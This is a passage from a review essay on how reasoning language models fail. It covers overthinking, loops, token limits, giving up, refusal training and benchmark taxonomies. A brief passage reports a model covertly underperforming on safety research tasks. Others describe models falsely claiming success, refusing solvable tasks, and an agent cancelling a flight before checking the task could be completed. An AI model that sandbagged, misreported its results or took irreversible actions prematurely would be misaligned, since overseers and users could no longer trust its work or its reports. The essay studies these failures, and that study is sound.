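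The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. First, they told the model to use a larger or smaller reasoning budget. Second, they gave no such instruction, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Each rank contained one answer to every question, so the longer answers did not come from harder questions.

With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. With longer reasoning its accuracy fell to around 85–90%, whichever way the researchers varied the length. When a question contained five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. It showed no such decline when the researchers used instructions to vary the length. The irrelevant statements may have confused DeepSeek-R1 on some attempts, causing both the longer reasoning and the wrong answer. The instructions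 also changed the length only modestly, which could have hidden a real effect of length.

The traces show how the extra reasoning made answers worse. Models identified the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant numbers and tried to use them. In a related test, the question was worded like a famous puzzle, the birthday paradox, but asked only how many rooms there were. The text mentioned "a room", so the answer was one. Models recognised the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more irrelevant material, probably because that made the puzzle harder to recognise.

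In another task, models had to predict a student's grade from real data about the student's habits. Study time was the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find cases where longer reasoning hurts, so the results show that it can make answers worse but don't measure how often it does. They found no comparable decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

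Reasoning just as clearly improves answers on problems that require many steps. In Caldarella and colleagues' experiment, it raised Qwen3's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 25.0% to 58.3%, despite all the answers lost during reasoning. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) scores models on simple and difficult questions together for this reason. It combines the two results with a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high, so a model cannot score well by always reasoning briefly. Claude Sonnet 4 with its thinking mode off got 97.4% of the simple questions right but only 32.1% of the difficult ones, for a combined score of 48.3.

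### Abandoning a good idea too early

Wang and colleagues argue that long failed traces often contain too little reasoning about any one idea. They call this underthinking. In their example, QwQ-32B-Preview began a 7,681-token response to a geometry problem with a sound approach, dropped it after 411 tokens, and went through 24 more approaches before guessing.

The underthinking score is the share of a failed response that comes after its first promising approach, which in this case is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 95%. A response with no promising approach scores zero, because the model's problem is then a lack of understanding.

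Two other language models judged whether each approach could lead to the correct answer, which they were given. An approach counted as promising if either model was fully confident that it could. More than 70% of incorrect responses contained at least one promising approach.

That figure depends heavily on the accuracy of the judging. In a check on 90 examples, the method wrongly accepted 18% of the approaches that had led to wrong answers. At that rate, a response with seven such approaches would have a 75% chance of containing at least one judged promising. Chance errors in judging responses with many approaches could therefore produce most of the result.

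Their intervention is better evidence. They lowered the probability of words that introduce a new approach, such as "alternatively", while QwQ-32B-Preview was writing. This made the model more accurate on difficult test sets without further training, so at least some of the switching had been harmful.

The same trace can be classified as both underthinking and harmful overthinking. Suppose a model gives the right answer if interrupted during its first approach, but a wrong one if left to continue. Caldarella and colleagues would call this harmful overthinking. Wang and colleagues would call it underthinking, because the model abandoned that approach before finishing it. The remedy for overthinking might be to stop sooner, while the remedy for underthinking might be to continue with the same approach. To choose between them, a researcher would need to know whether the model had already established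 the answer when interrupted or had only made a good start.

### Attempts that never finish

Some runaway generations are loops, and others are reasoning explosions, in which a chain of valid steps outgrows the length limit. A third form is endless search, in which the text keeps changing but the model never settles on an answer. Gema and colleagues saw behaviour close to endless search in the longest traces on logic puzzles, where models tried every possible arrangement and kept returning to deductions they had already made.

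In their temporal reasoning study, Zhou, Wang and colleagues examined 20 unreadable outputs from each of six models. The table gives the share of those outputs in each category:

| Model | Loop | Reasoning explosion | Broken format |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 95% | 5% | 0% |
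| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The percentages cover only failed outputs, so they do not measure how often each model loops. Two other models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no unreadable outputs in 1,200 attempts each under the same token limit, so running out of tokens was not inevitable on these puzzles.

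### How a length limit creates failures

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning explosions were concentrated at the highest of six difficulty levels, where 74 of its 200 attempts ran out of space. No other level had more than 18. Of the 126 attempts it finished at the highest level, it got 125 right, including four with a faulty step in the reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1 scored only about 63% on the hardest puzzles, but it rarely got one wrong when it finished an attempt. Its ability probably lies between what these two results suggest, because the unfinished attempts were likely on the hardest of these puzzles. But the failures give little evidence of faulty logic.

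A much smaller study, *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, found a similar pattern in 45 attempts by three reasoning models at 15 competition problems. In 8 of the 11 errors, the length limit cut off a correct approach. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 48% to 91%. Some of those eight attempts might still have failed with more space.

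Vira and Harris varied the limit directly on 75 tasks from their spatial benchmark. They told the model its limit in the prompt, and the limit covered both the reasoning and the answer:

| Limit in tokens | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 32,768 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| About 64,000 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

At the lowest token limit, GPT-5.2 solved about three tasks, and many of its failures were probably attempts that ran out of tokens before finishing. Raising the limit to 32,768 tokens removed most of the failures. A failure taxonomy built at the lowest limit would reflect the limit more than the model's spatial reasoning.

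The drop from 0.76 to 0.73 amounts to about two tasks, which is too few to be good evidence of harmful overthinking. The safer conclusion is that raising the token limit stopped helping. Both models continued to use more tokens at the highest limit without becoming more accurate, which suggests that most of the remaining failures had some cause other than a lack of tokens.

The simplest way to tell whether unfinished attempts only needed more room or could not finish is to rerun them with a higher output limit. A reasoning explosion should then end, while a loop will usually keep repeating. If a failure study reports results at only one limit, its counts alone can't separate the two.

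### Why reasoning models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on AIME problems at different temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. A response counted as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures. Smaller models looped more often, with rates of 76% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 37% for a related 32-billion-parameter model. Models also looped more often on harder problems. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest AIME problems and 13% of attempts at the easiest.

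Pipis and colleagues compared models with the teacher models they learned from, and conclude that imperfect learning is a main cause of looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, which wrote the traces it was trained on, looped in only 4%. If the student had learned the teacher's behaviour perfectly, the rates would have been about the same.

They use a simple model to explain how this could happen. Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 1 − p and goes back to an earlier point with probability p. The student can easily learn to go back, but it can't tell which of n possible next steps is correct for the problem. The best it can do is divide the probability 1 − p equally among them, so each step gets (1 − p)/n, while going back keeps probability p.

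In one experiment, small models learned to find a path through a network with five branches. The training examples made progress 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. A model that couldn't recognise the right branch would split the 70% evenly, giving each branch 14%. At temperature zero, it would always choose the most probable step, which is returning to the start, so it would loop forever.

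A higher temperature lets the student try a branch, but the right one has a probability of only 14%. The student would need about seven choices at the junction, on average, to pick it, compared with one or two for a perfect learner. This is consistent with what Pipis and colleagues found in real models, where raising the temperature removed most loops but left the students' traces longer than their teacher's. They therefore regard temperature as a stopgap.

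Their second mechanism can occur without a difficult step. If several options are almost equally good, a small error in learning can make the model slightly favour one. When a similar choice comes up later, the model tends to favour the same option again. On one AIME divisibility problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started over, then repeated the same mistake and contradiction several more times.

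### What happens inside a loop

Duan, Pang and colleagues (*Circular Reasoning*, 2026) built a benchmark of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, including long calculations, logical paradoxes and puzzles about moving discs between pegs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them. With thinking on, two closed models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looped on 4.7% and 5.3% respectively. Most models looped rarely or never on ordinary difficult benchmarks, so the higher rates apply to problems chosen to cause loops.

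Duan and colleagues separate loops of digits from loops of statements. Digit loops occurred in every type of model, and some could be legitimate, since long division often produces a repeating decimal. Statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. They made up most of the loops from the 7-billion-parameter model described above, but ordinary models trained to follow instructions produced them on fewer than 3% of problems.

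According to their analysis, a statement loop usually starts when the model can't find a solution but keeps generating text. Sentences beginning with "But" or "Wait" become more frequent. The model first restates the same few ideas in different words, then repeats itself word for word. Token entropy, the measure of uncertainty that rises where many errors begin, then drops almost to zero. Low entropy can therefore mean that a model is stuck, which is a problem for methods that select the continuation with the least uncertainty.

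Duan and colleagues also propose that loops persist because the models attend most to the beginning of the text and to the most recent part. Once the recent part is repetitive, it makes further repetition more likely. Pipis and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in repeating a passage grows with each repetition. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the attention pattern comes from comparing looping traces with normal ones. Duan and colleagues did not show that changing the attention would end a loop.

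The two studies appear to disagree about whether a model's size affects how often it loops. Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation. However, in their results for three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen, the looping rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. The rate for three Qwen3 models stayed between 27% and 31%. Larger models seem to loop less within some families, but differences in training between families can have a larger effect.

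### Repetition in newer models

The strongest models in both loop studies have since been replaced. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about later models in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. They asked 19 models to revise short texts until they met exact requirements, such as a given number of words. After each attempt, a program listed everything that was still wrong, and the model could revise the text up to eight times.

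GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, so neither had many failures to study. The other 17 models averaged about 50%. Failed runs often repeated an earlier draft exactly, and a run that had done this was much less likely to succeed later. This repetition between attempts may have different causes from repetition within a trace.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the earlier text was keeping the models stuck. They removed the previous drafts and feedback, leaving only the current draft and the list of its faults. This changed how often models escaped the repetition but did not reliably help them finish the task.

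## When does a model give up, and is that a reasoning failure?

A model may fail to give an answer because the problem is too hard for it, because the question has no answer, or because the checking program cannot read its output. Benchmarks often record all three as the same failure, although declining to answer is sometimes the best response.

### Five behaviours that can share a label

The table shows five ways of failing to deliver the answer to the tank problem, which is 86 litres:

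| Behaviour | Response | Could it be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest admission | "I could not solve this", after a real attempt | Yes, if the model would otherwise probably give a wrong answer |
| Unjustified refusal | "The answer cannot be determined" | No, because the problem contains everything needed |
| Empty or placeholder output | A blank, or "0" | No, because an admission would tell the reader more |
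| Silently easier problem | 81, the volume before the 5 litres are added | No, unless the model states what it left out |
| Format failure | "Eighty-six", where the program accepts only digits | The reasoning is right, but the output is unusable |

A refusal is justified when the question leaves out information needed to answer it. If the problem doesn't give the starting volume, for example, "the answer cannot be determined" is the correct reply.

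Vira and Harris's label Evasion/Forfeit can cover every row except the silently easier problem.

The output also doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without saying so. A model that seems unable to do a task may therefore be unwilling to do it.

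### Models that almost never refuse

Guan and colleagues tested whether models stop when a problem is too hard for them. They used Countdown puzzles with three to eight numbers, which need no outside knowledge, so missing facts could not explain a failure. They ran five open-weight models, once with ordinary instructions and once with an explicit invitation to answer that a puzzle was too hard.

With ordinary instructions, the models essentially never refused, except that DeepSeek-V3.2 expressed some doubt about its ability in under 1% of responses. Qwen3-8B did not decline the eight-number puzzles, even though it got more than 65% of them wrong. Inviting the models to refuse led DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B to decline some puzzles but had no effect on gpt-oss-120b. On the hardest puzzles, more than 80% of the futile attempts still occurred despite the invitation.

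The claim that models never refuse may be too strong. A later table in the same paper gives refusal rates of 13.9% for Qwen3-8B and 7.9% for Qwen3-14B before training. The two experiments may have used different prompts, but Guan and colleagues do not explain the difference.

They sorted the futile attempts into three patterns:

| Pattern | What the model does | Share of futile attempts |
|---|---|---|
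| Specious reasoning | Presents a coherent derivation with a subtle error | 57–68%, depending on difficulty |
| Endless generation | Keeps trying new combinations without stopping | 30–40% |
| Degenerate repetition | Repeats the same steps | 13%, falling to 2% as difficulty rises |

A longer expression has more places for an unnoticed mistake, so specious answers could become more common on harder puzzles without any change in how the model works. The shares of specious answers therefore don't establish Guan and colleagues' conclusion that models under pressure fabricate increasingly sophisticated justifications.

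The patterns also overlap. In the printed example of degenerate repetition, the model made more than 50 failed attempts to reach 275, then submitted an expression that evaluated to 280 and claimed that it equalled 275. A rater who looked only at the ending would probably call that specious reasoning.

### When refusing is the better choice

To judge whether a refusal was appropriate, Guan and colleagues first estimated what the model could do. They sampled several answers to each puzzle and called the puzzle solvable if the model got it right more than half the time. This gives four outcomes, with the shares they report for the two kinds of mistake by Qwen3-32B:

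| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Ideal answer | Over-conservative (3.4%) |
| Unsolvable | Over-confident (20%) | Ideal refusal |

Over-confidence was about six times as common as excessive caution. As the puzzles got harder, the share of unsolvable puzzles the model refused fell from 100% to 30%, while the share of solvable puzzles it refused rose from 0% to 10%. Attempting an unsolvable puzzle took two to three times as many tokens as refusing it.

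A puzzle can be called "unsolvable" here even if it has an answer, because the label depends on how often the model solves it. Even puzzles that the model solves 45% of the time are labelled unsolvable, and any attempt at them counts as over-confident, including a correct one.

The researchers then trained models to refuse more often where appropriate, using a method they call CaRL. It gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is:

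p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

The expected reward for answering is above zero only when p, the chance of a correct answer, is more than one half, so the scheme favours refusing exactly the puzzles classed as unsolvable. Scoring a wrong answer at −3 would raise the threshold to 75%, which might suit a medical question better than a number puzzle. Under the more usual scheme of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess is never worse than a refusal.

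The smaller model did not learn to refuse from reward alone, because it almost never refused during training and so rarely received the reward for refusing. CaRL deals with this by editing failed attempts into refusals. It removes the final answer, inserts an apology and has the model summarise how far it got. It then adds the edited response to the training data with a reward of 0, alongside the original, which has a reward of −1.

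The table shows the results for the two trained models. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the accuracy and reliability figures in the paper, and the remaining responses were refusals:

| Model and test | Right before | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Countdown | 59.7% | 61.0% | 26% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B, Countdown | 63.3% | 67.3% | 29% | Under 1% |
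| Qwen3-8B, Sudoku | 46.9% | 46.3% | 48% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B, Sudoku | 50.8% | 44.9% | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 75.4% | 74.6% | 25% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 59.9% | 58.3% | 40% | 23% |

The models were trained only on Countdown, so the other rows show whether the habit carries over to other tasks. It did, with some loss of accuracy. The largest loss was on Sudoku, where Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by about six percentage points while its share of wrong answers fell by about 20. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

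Simpler training did worse. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of correct answers and suitable refusals worked fairly well on Countdown, but it made both models refuse more than 90% of the Sudoku puzzles and solve none. Ordinary training for accuracy raised Qwen3-8B's Countdown score to 64.1%, but 99% of its remaining failures were wrong answers rather than refusals.

In one printed example, the trained model had to make 151 from eight numbers. It got no closer than 89 and gave up with an apology, although a solution existed. Its honest answer was far more useful than the untrained model's repeated false claims of success, but the model had still failed to solve the puzzle.

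### Why another benchmark found so much evasion

On Vira and Harris's spatial benchmark, the judge model labelled 68% of GPT-5.2's failures as Evasion/Forfeit when GPT-5.2 had no tools. That share is hard to reconcile with the fact that the models almost never refuse.

Part of the difference arises because the 68% is a share of failures, while Guan and colleagues report refusals as a share of all responses. GPT-5.2 scored 57.6% overall, so evasion probably affected somewhat under a third of its attempts, which is still much more than zero.

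Differences in definition explain some of the remaining gap. Guan and colleagues identified refusals by explicit phrases such as "Sorry, I can't solve the problem". They would therefore count an empty list as an incorrect answer, whereas Vira and Harris would count it as evasion. Vira and Harris's published shares do not separate open refusals from blanks and unreadable outputs, so the size of this effect is unknown.

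The tasks also require very different amounts of output. A Countdown answer is one line of arithmetic, and a model can easily write a plausible wrong one. The spatial tasks can require a list of 1,000 cubes, a loop of 420 pipes, or a hemisphere of Lego bricks (one valid solution used 1,524). A model that has not found a solution to one of these would have to write a great deal just to produce a plausible wrong answer.

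The results with tools fit this explanation. When GPT-5.2 could run code, which can generate a long list automatically, evasion fell from 68% to 44% of its failures. Its score rose by 48 points on Delaunay triangulation and by 68.5 points on covering a shape with the shadows of tetrahedra.

However, output length can't fully explain why models give up. GPT-5.2 scored 90% on the pipe loops without tools. In one triangulation task, a model returned an empty list with the explanation that the problem was computationally infeasible, although triangulating even a few dozen points takes well under a hundred triangles. The obstacle was probably the calculation needed to find the triangles by hand.

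The share of failures classified as evasion also varies by model. On the same tasks, most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures were classified as Local-Only, and at most 32% as evasion. Tools had the opposite effect on that model, roughly tripling its share of evasion.

Whether a model gives up also depends on the task. DeepSeek V3.2 showed almost no sign of refusing on Countdown, but it often gave up on the hard topological puzzles in *TopoBench* (2026), where a judge model labelled 464 of its 592 failures "explicit surrender". These attempts averaged about 42,400 tokens, roughly twice the length of its correct ones, and none was shorter than 22,305. The model evidently worked on the puzzles at length before giving up, although harder puzzles produced both longer traces and more surrenders.

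These lengths suggest that the conflict may also arise because a tight token limit can cut off a response before the model gives up. In Guan and colleagues' example of endless generation, the output stopped at a limit of 32,000 tokens. Most of DeepSeek V3.2's surrenders on *TopoBench* would have exceeded that limit, so a rater would have seen only an unfinished search. A tight limit cannot explain the specious answers, which made up most of the futile attempts on Countdown.

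The evidence favours a combination of a broader label, more demanding outputs and real differences between models. Testing GPT-5.2 on Countdown and separating explicit refusals from blank answers in the spatial benchmark would show how much each contributes.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A model could also give up without saying so, by no longer trying as problems get harder. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reported this pattern in reasoning models and set off a public argument about whether they reason at all.

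"The Illusion of Thinking" uses four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The other two involve swapping checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

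A simulator checked every move, and any illegal move made the solution wrong. The researchers collected 25 responses for each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per response for the models whose traces they could read. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used less text. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones.

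Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed. The models then began to use fewer, even though most responses were well below the length limit. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Giving the models the solution procedure for two of the puzzles hardly helped. The researchers took the results as evidence of a fundamental limit on how these models reason.

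The best-known reply came from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which made three main objections:

- Some models shortened their answers on purpose. In one replication, a model stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long".
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the researchers had tested such cases and counted the failures against the models.
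- When asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

Claude Opus wrote most of the reply. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had intended the reply as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. Its objections still need answers on their merits, and the one about impossible puzzles was correct.

The objection about length is weaker than it first appeared. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit. In the corrected version of his reply, Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before nine disks, long before they reached the token limit, and suggests that they misjudged how many tokens they had.

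Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version of the paper. They removed the Tower of Hanoi results above 12 disks and the River Crossing results with six or more pairs. They also pointed out that the models usually made an illegal move early, at around move 40 to 50 of 255 with 8 disks. Shortening the output to save space does not by itself explain an illegal move at that point.

The program test doesn't settle the matter either. The procedure for the Tower of Hanoi is famous, so a model may be able to write the program from memory. The test shows that models can produce the method, but not that they can carry out hundreds of steps correctly without running the program, which is the ability Shojaee and colleagues were measuring.

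The study also covered only responses in the requested format. That makes sense for studying moves, but it would probably exclude responses in which the model openly declined or trailed off with "and so on". The study is therefore better evidence about wrong solutions than about refusals.

### Later tests of the puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long outputs, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, with each request starting from the position reached so far. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks, so output length could not have been the only cause.

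The number of tokens also fell at that point. The total is a poor measure of effort because an early mistake made a trial shorter, but the average per request fell too. The researchers interpret this as the model implicitly recognising that the task was beyond it. When they had two copies of the model solve the puzzle together, token use stayed high, but the pair did worse and often moved back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

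River Crossing produced a very different result. When tested only on solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Solution length was therefore not the main obstacle on this puzzle.

Small errors that add up may explain much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a version with 10 disks and shuffled labels, which rules out memorised solutions, and asked only for the opening moves. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, in the pattern expected if small random errors accumulate.

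A constant error rate per move does not fit Shojaee and colleagues' results. A first error at about move 45 suggests a risk of roughly 2% per move. At that rate, a model would complete the 31 moves of the 5-disk puzzle only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right. It also failed earlier with 12 disks than with 10. The risk per move seems to grow with the number of disks, or the models may be better at checking short solutions.

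Shojaee and colleagues argue that random error doesn't explain DeepSeek-R1's collapse, because the model still collapsed at temperature zero. But even at that setting, a model makes an error whenever its most probable token is wrong.

Newer models still have this difficulty when they work without tools. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models got about 1% of the deepest problems right without tools and 88% with them. All the requests without tools ran to completion, so technical failures did not cause the low score. These results support part of each side's case, because the models could produce a procedure that solved the problem but could not reliably carry out that many steps themselves.

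Later models also show this fall in effort. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) compared failed attempts at four levels of difficulty. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the average output of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 101,700 tokens to 73,900, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 31,300 to 19,900. The models also changed strategy more often per thousand tokens, which suggests that they abandoned each approach sooner. Kimi K2.6 was an exception to the fall in output, writing slightly more at the hardest level than at the easiest.

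On the interactive puzzles in *TuringSpace*, stronger models reserved more of their thinking for hard tasks, while weaker ones thought almost as long about easy tasks as about hard ones. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, averaged only 319 thinking tokens per attempt. Token counts alone therefore can't distinguish efficient work from an abandoned attempt, since either can produce a short trace. The essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* warns more generally against overlooking mundane explanations of such results in favour of grand ones.

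### Answering questions that have no answer

Models also make the opposite mistake and keep working when they should decline. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied questions that were missing a fact needed for a unique answer, as the tank problem would be without its starting volume. They also paired stories with questions that didn't match them, and wrote formulas with undefined variables.

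The table shows results for 582 school mathematics problems, each tested with and without the necessary fact. GPT-4o is the only one of these four that is not a reasoning model:

| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, missing fact | Declined when fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

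The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when the question could not be answered. Besides wasting text, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 usually gave an unsupported answer. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often identified the missing fact early. The models then went back over the question, questioned their own reasoning and guessed at what the user had meant. They had already found the reason to stop but did not act on it. Similarly, models made errors in proofs that they recognised when asked about those errors separately.

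Reasoning models differ less from ordinary models than the paper's overall claim suggests. OpenAI's o1 declined more often than GPT-4o, which still attempted over half of the impossible questions. Obvious flaws were also much easier to catch. DeepSeek-R1 declined 84.3% of the time when the question had nothing to do with the story. GPT-4o also judged the responses, including its own.

*DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem using 150 trick prompts, including 50 that were unanswerable. Reasoning models used up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. On the unanswerable prompts, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 0% to 20% when instructions explained how to respond, while GPT-4o's rose from 42% to 98%. These scores used a 1,000-token limit, so a model that reached the right conclusion later scored zero.

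More recent models still have trouble. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, gave 17 models pairs of almost identical tasks in simulated workplaces and online services. One task in each pair was sound, while the other had a flaw, such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a broken tool, that should have made the model refuse or ask for clarification.

A model got credit for a pair only if it handled both the sound task and the flawed one correctly. A model that always acted or always refused would therefore score zero, and one that chose at random could not exceed 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. A model's performance on the sound tasks was a weak predictor of whether it would recognise the flawed ones.

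Some models refused too late, after they had already acted. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure might cancel the flight, then find that no suitable seat exists and report the problem. Its final message would look like an honest admission. A rater who read that message without the record of actions would miss the most serious part of the failure, which is that the agent cancelled the flight before checking for a seat.

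### When the required format causes the failure

Some models reach all or most of an answer but fail to write it in the required format. On a task in Vira and Harris's benchmark that asks for a maze as a grid of characters, models without tools typically produced rows of different lengths or left rows out. The grading program rejects these grids before checking the maze itself. The cause may be careless formatting, or it may be the same difficulty with keeping count that makes long calculations fail.

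In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) tested whether a strict format can hinder a model. Zhou gave Qwen3-8B 100 multi-hop questions and up to five attempts at each. After a failed attempt, the model had to diagnose its mistake before trying again. In one condition it wrote the diagnosis freely. In the other it had to follow a fixed structure, choosing one of five error types and stating a rule for correcting the error.

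The study used constrained decoding to enforce the structure. Before the model chooses each token, a program sets to zero the probability of every token that would break the format. The output therefore always has the right form, whatever its content.

Accuracy was 50% with free diagnoses and 38% with structured ones. With structured diagnoses, 23 successes became failures and 11 failures became successes. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059) and comes from one small model, so it is suggestive at best.

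In 96 of the 100 first diagnoses, the model attributed its error to the format of its answer. On 58 questions, it repeated that diagnosis until its attempts ran out. In one case, it corrected the format twice before identifying that it had looked in the wrong passage, and then answered correctly.

Zhou attributes this to the effort of satisfying the structure, which leaves the model less capacity to find the real mistake, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. The constraint applied to the diagnosis, not the answer, and the list of error types included formatting. The model may have favoured that category, and perhaps would have done so if given the same list without an enforced structure. Adding that condition to the experiment would separate the effect of the categories from the effect of the format.

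## Do the same failures appear in other tasks and models?

A claim that language models fail in the same ways everywhere can mean three different things:

- Coverage: the same list of categories fits the failures in other tasks and models.
- Shares: each category makes up about the same percentage of the failures.
- Rankings: the models that show a failure most in one task also show it most in another.

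Suppose raters sort the failures of two models into "gave up" and "other" on three tasks. The table gives the share labelled "gave up":

| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Task 2 | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Task 3 | 30% | 10% | 20% |

The two categories cover every failure on all three tasks. The average share triples from task 1 to task 2, but the ranking stays the same. On task 3, the ranking is the reverse of task 1's, even though the average share is the same. A study can therefore show that the categories cover every failure without showing anything about their shares, and the average share can stay the same whatever the ranking.

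### Logic exams and multi-hop questions

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) compared two kinds of task. LogiQA and ReClor contain exam questions about the logic of a short passage, while MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which Chu and colleagues also used, contain multi-hop questions. Ten models answered questions from all four datasets. Qwen3.5-27B then wrote a free-form critique of each step in a sample of the traces and flagged more than 30,000 steps as unsupported by the passages. Some of these steps came from responses with correct answers, so shares based on them are shares of faulty steps rather than of failed responses.

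A program grouped the critiques by similarity, and the researchers merged the groups into eight categories. Four describe inference errors, such as reversing a logical relationship or concluding more than the premises allow. The other four describe grounding errors, such as inventing a fact or attaching it to the wrong person. The two kinds hardly overlapped:

| Dataset | Inference errors | Grounding errors |
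|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| ReClor | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Some difference is to be expected, because the multi-hop questions came with about 1,560 words of text, compared with about 130 for the logic questions, and so gave the models many more facts to confuse. But the split is suspiciously clean, probably in part because of how the researchers assigned groups to categories. They put about 1,500 critiques that the program had grouped as "Invalid Logical Leaps" under a grounding category. When they repeated the process with critiques by Gemma-4-31B, they put a group called "Invalid Logical Leap" under an inference category. The same kind of mistake can apparently count as a grounding or an inference failure, depending on the dataset.

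The later labels can't show whether the same failures appear in different tasks, because the three judge models that labelled all 160,000 traces were given only four categories for each dataset. If a model misquoted the passage in a LogiQA question, for example, the judges had to choose an inference category. No category applies to both logic and multi-hop questions, so the study also can't show whether a model prone to an error in one is prone to it in the other.

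GRACE provides better evidence that the same categories can cover the errors even when the share of errors in each category changes. The second round of critiques led to the same eight categories, so the list did not depend on one model's way of describing errors. But when the researchers matched Gemma's critiques of the original steps to those categories, Reversed Reasoning accounted for 13.3% of the inference errors, compared with 25.7% in Qwen's critiques.

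The shares also changed between two samples from the same models and datasets. Reversed Reasoning and Rule Violation together made up 54.4% of the inference errors in the sample used to build the categories, but about 31% in the final test set. Pham and colleagues chose the test traces because the judge models disagreed about them, and people assigned the final labels. Either the selection or the change of rater could explain the difference.

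### The same list across 35 datasets

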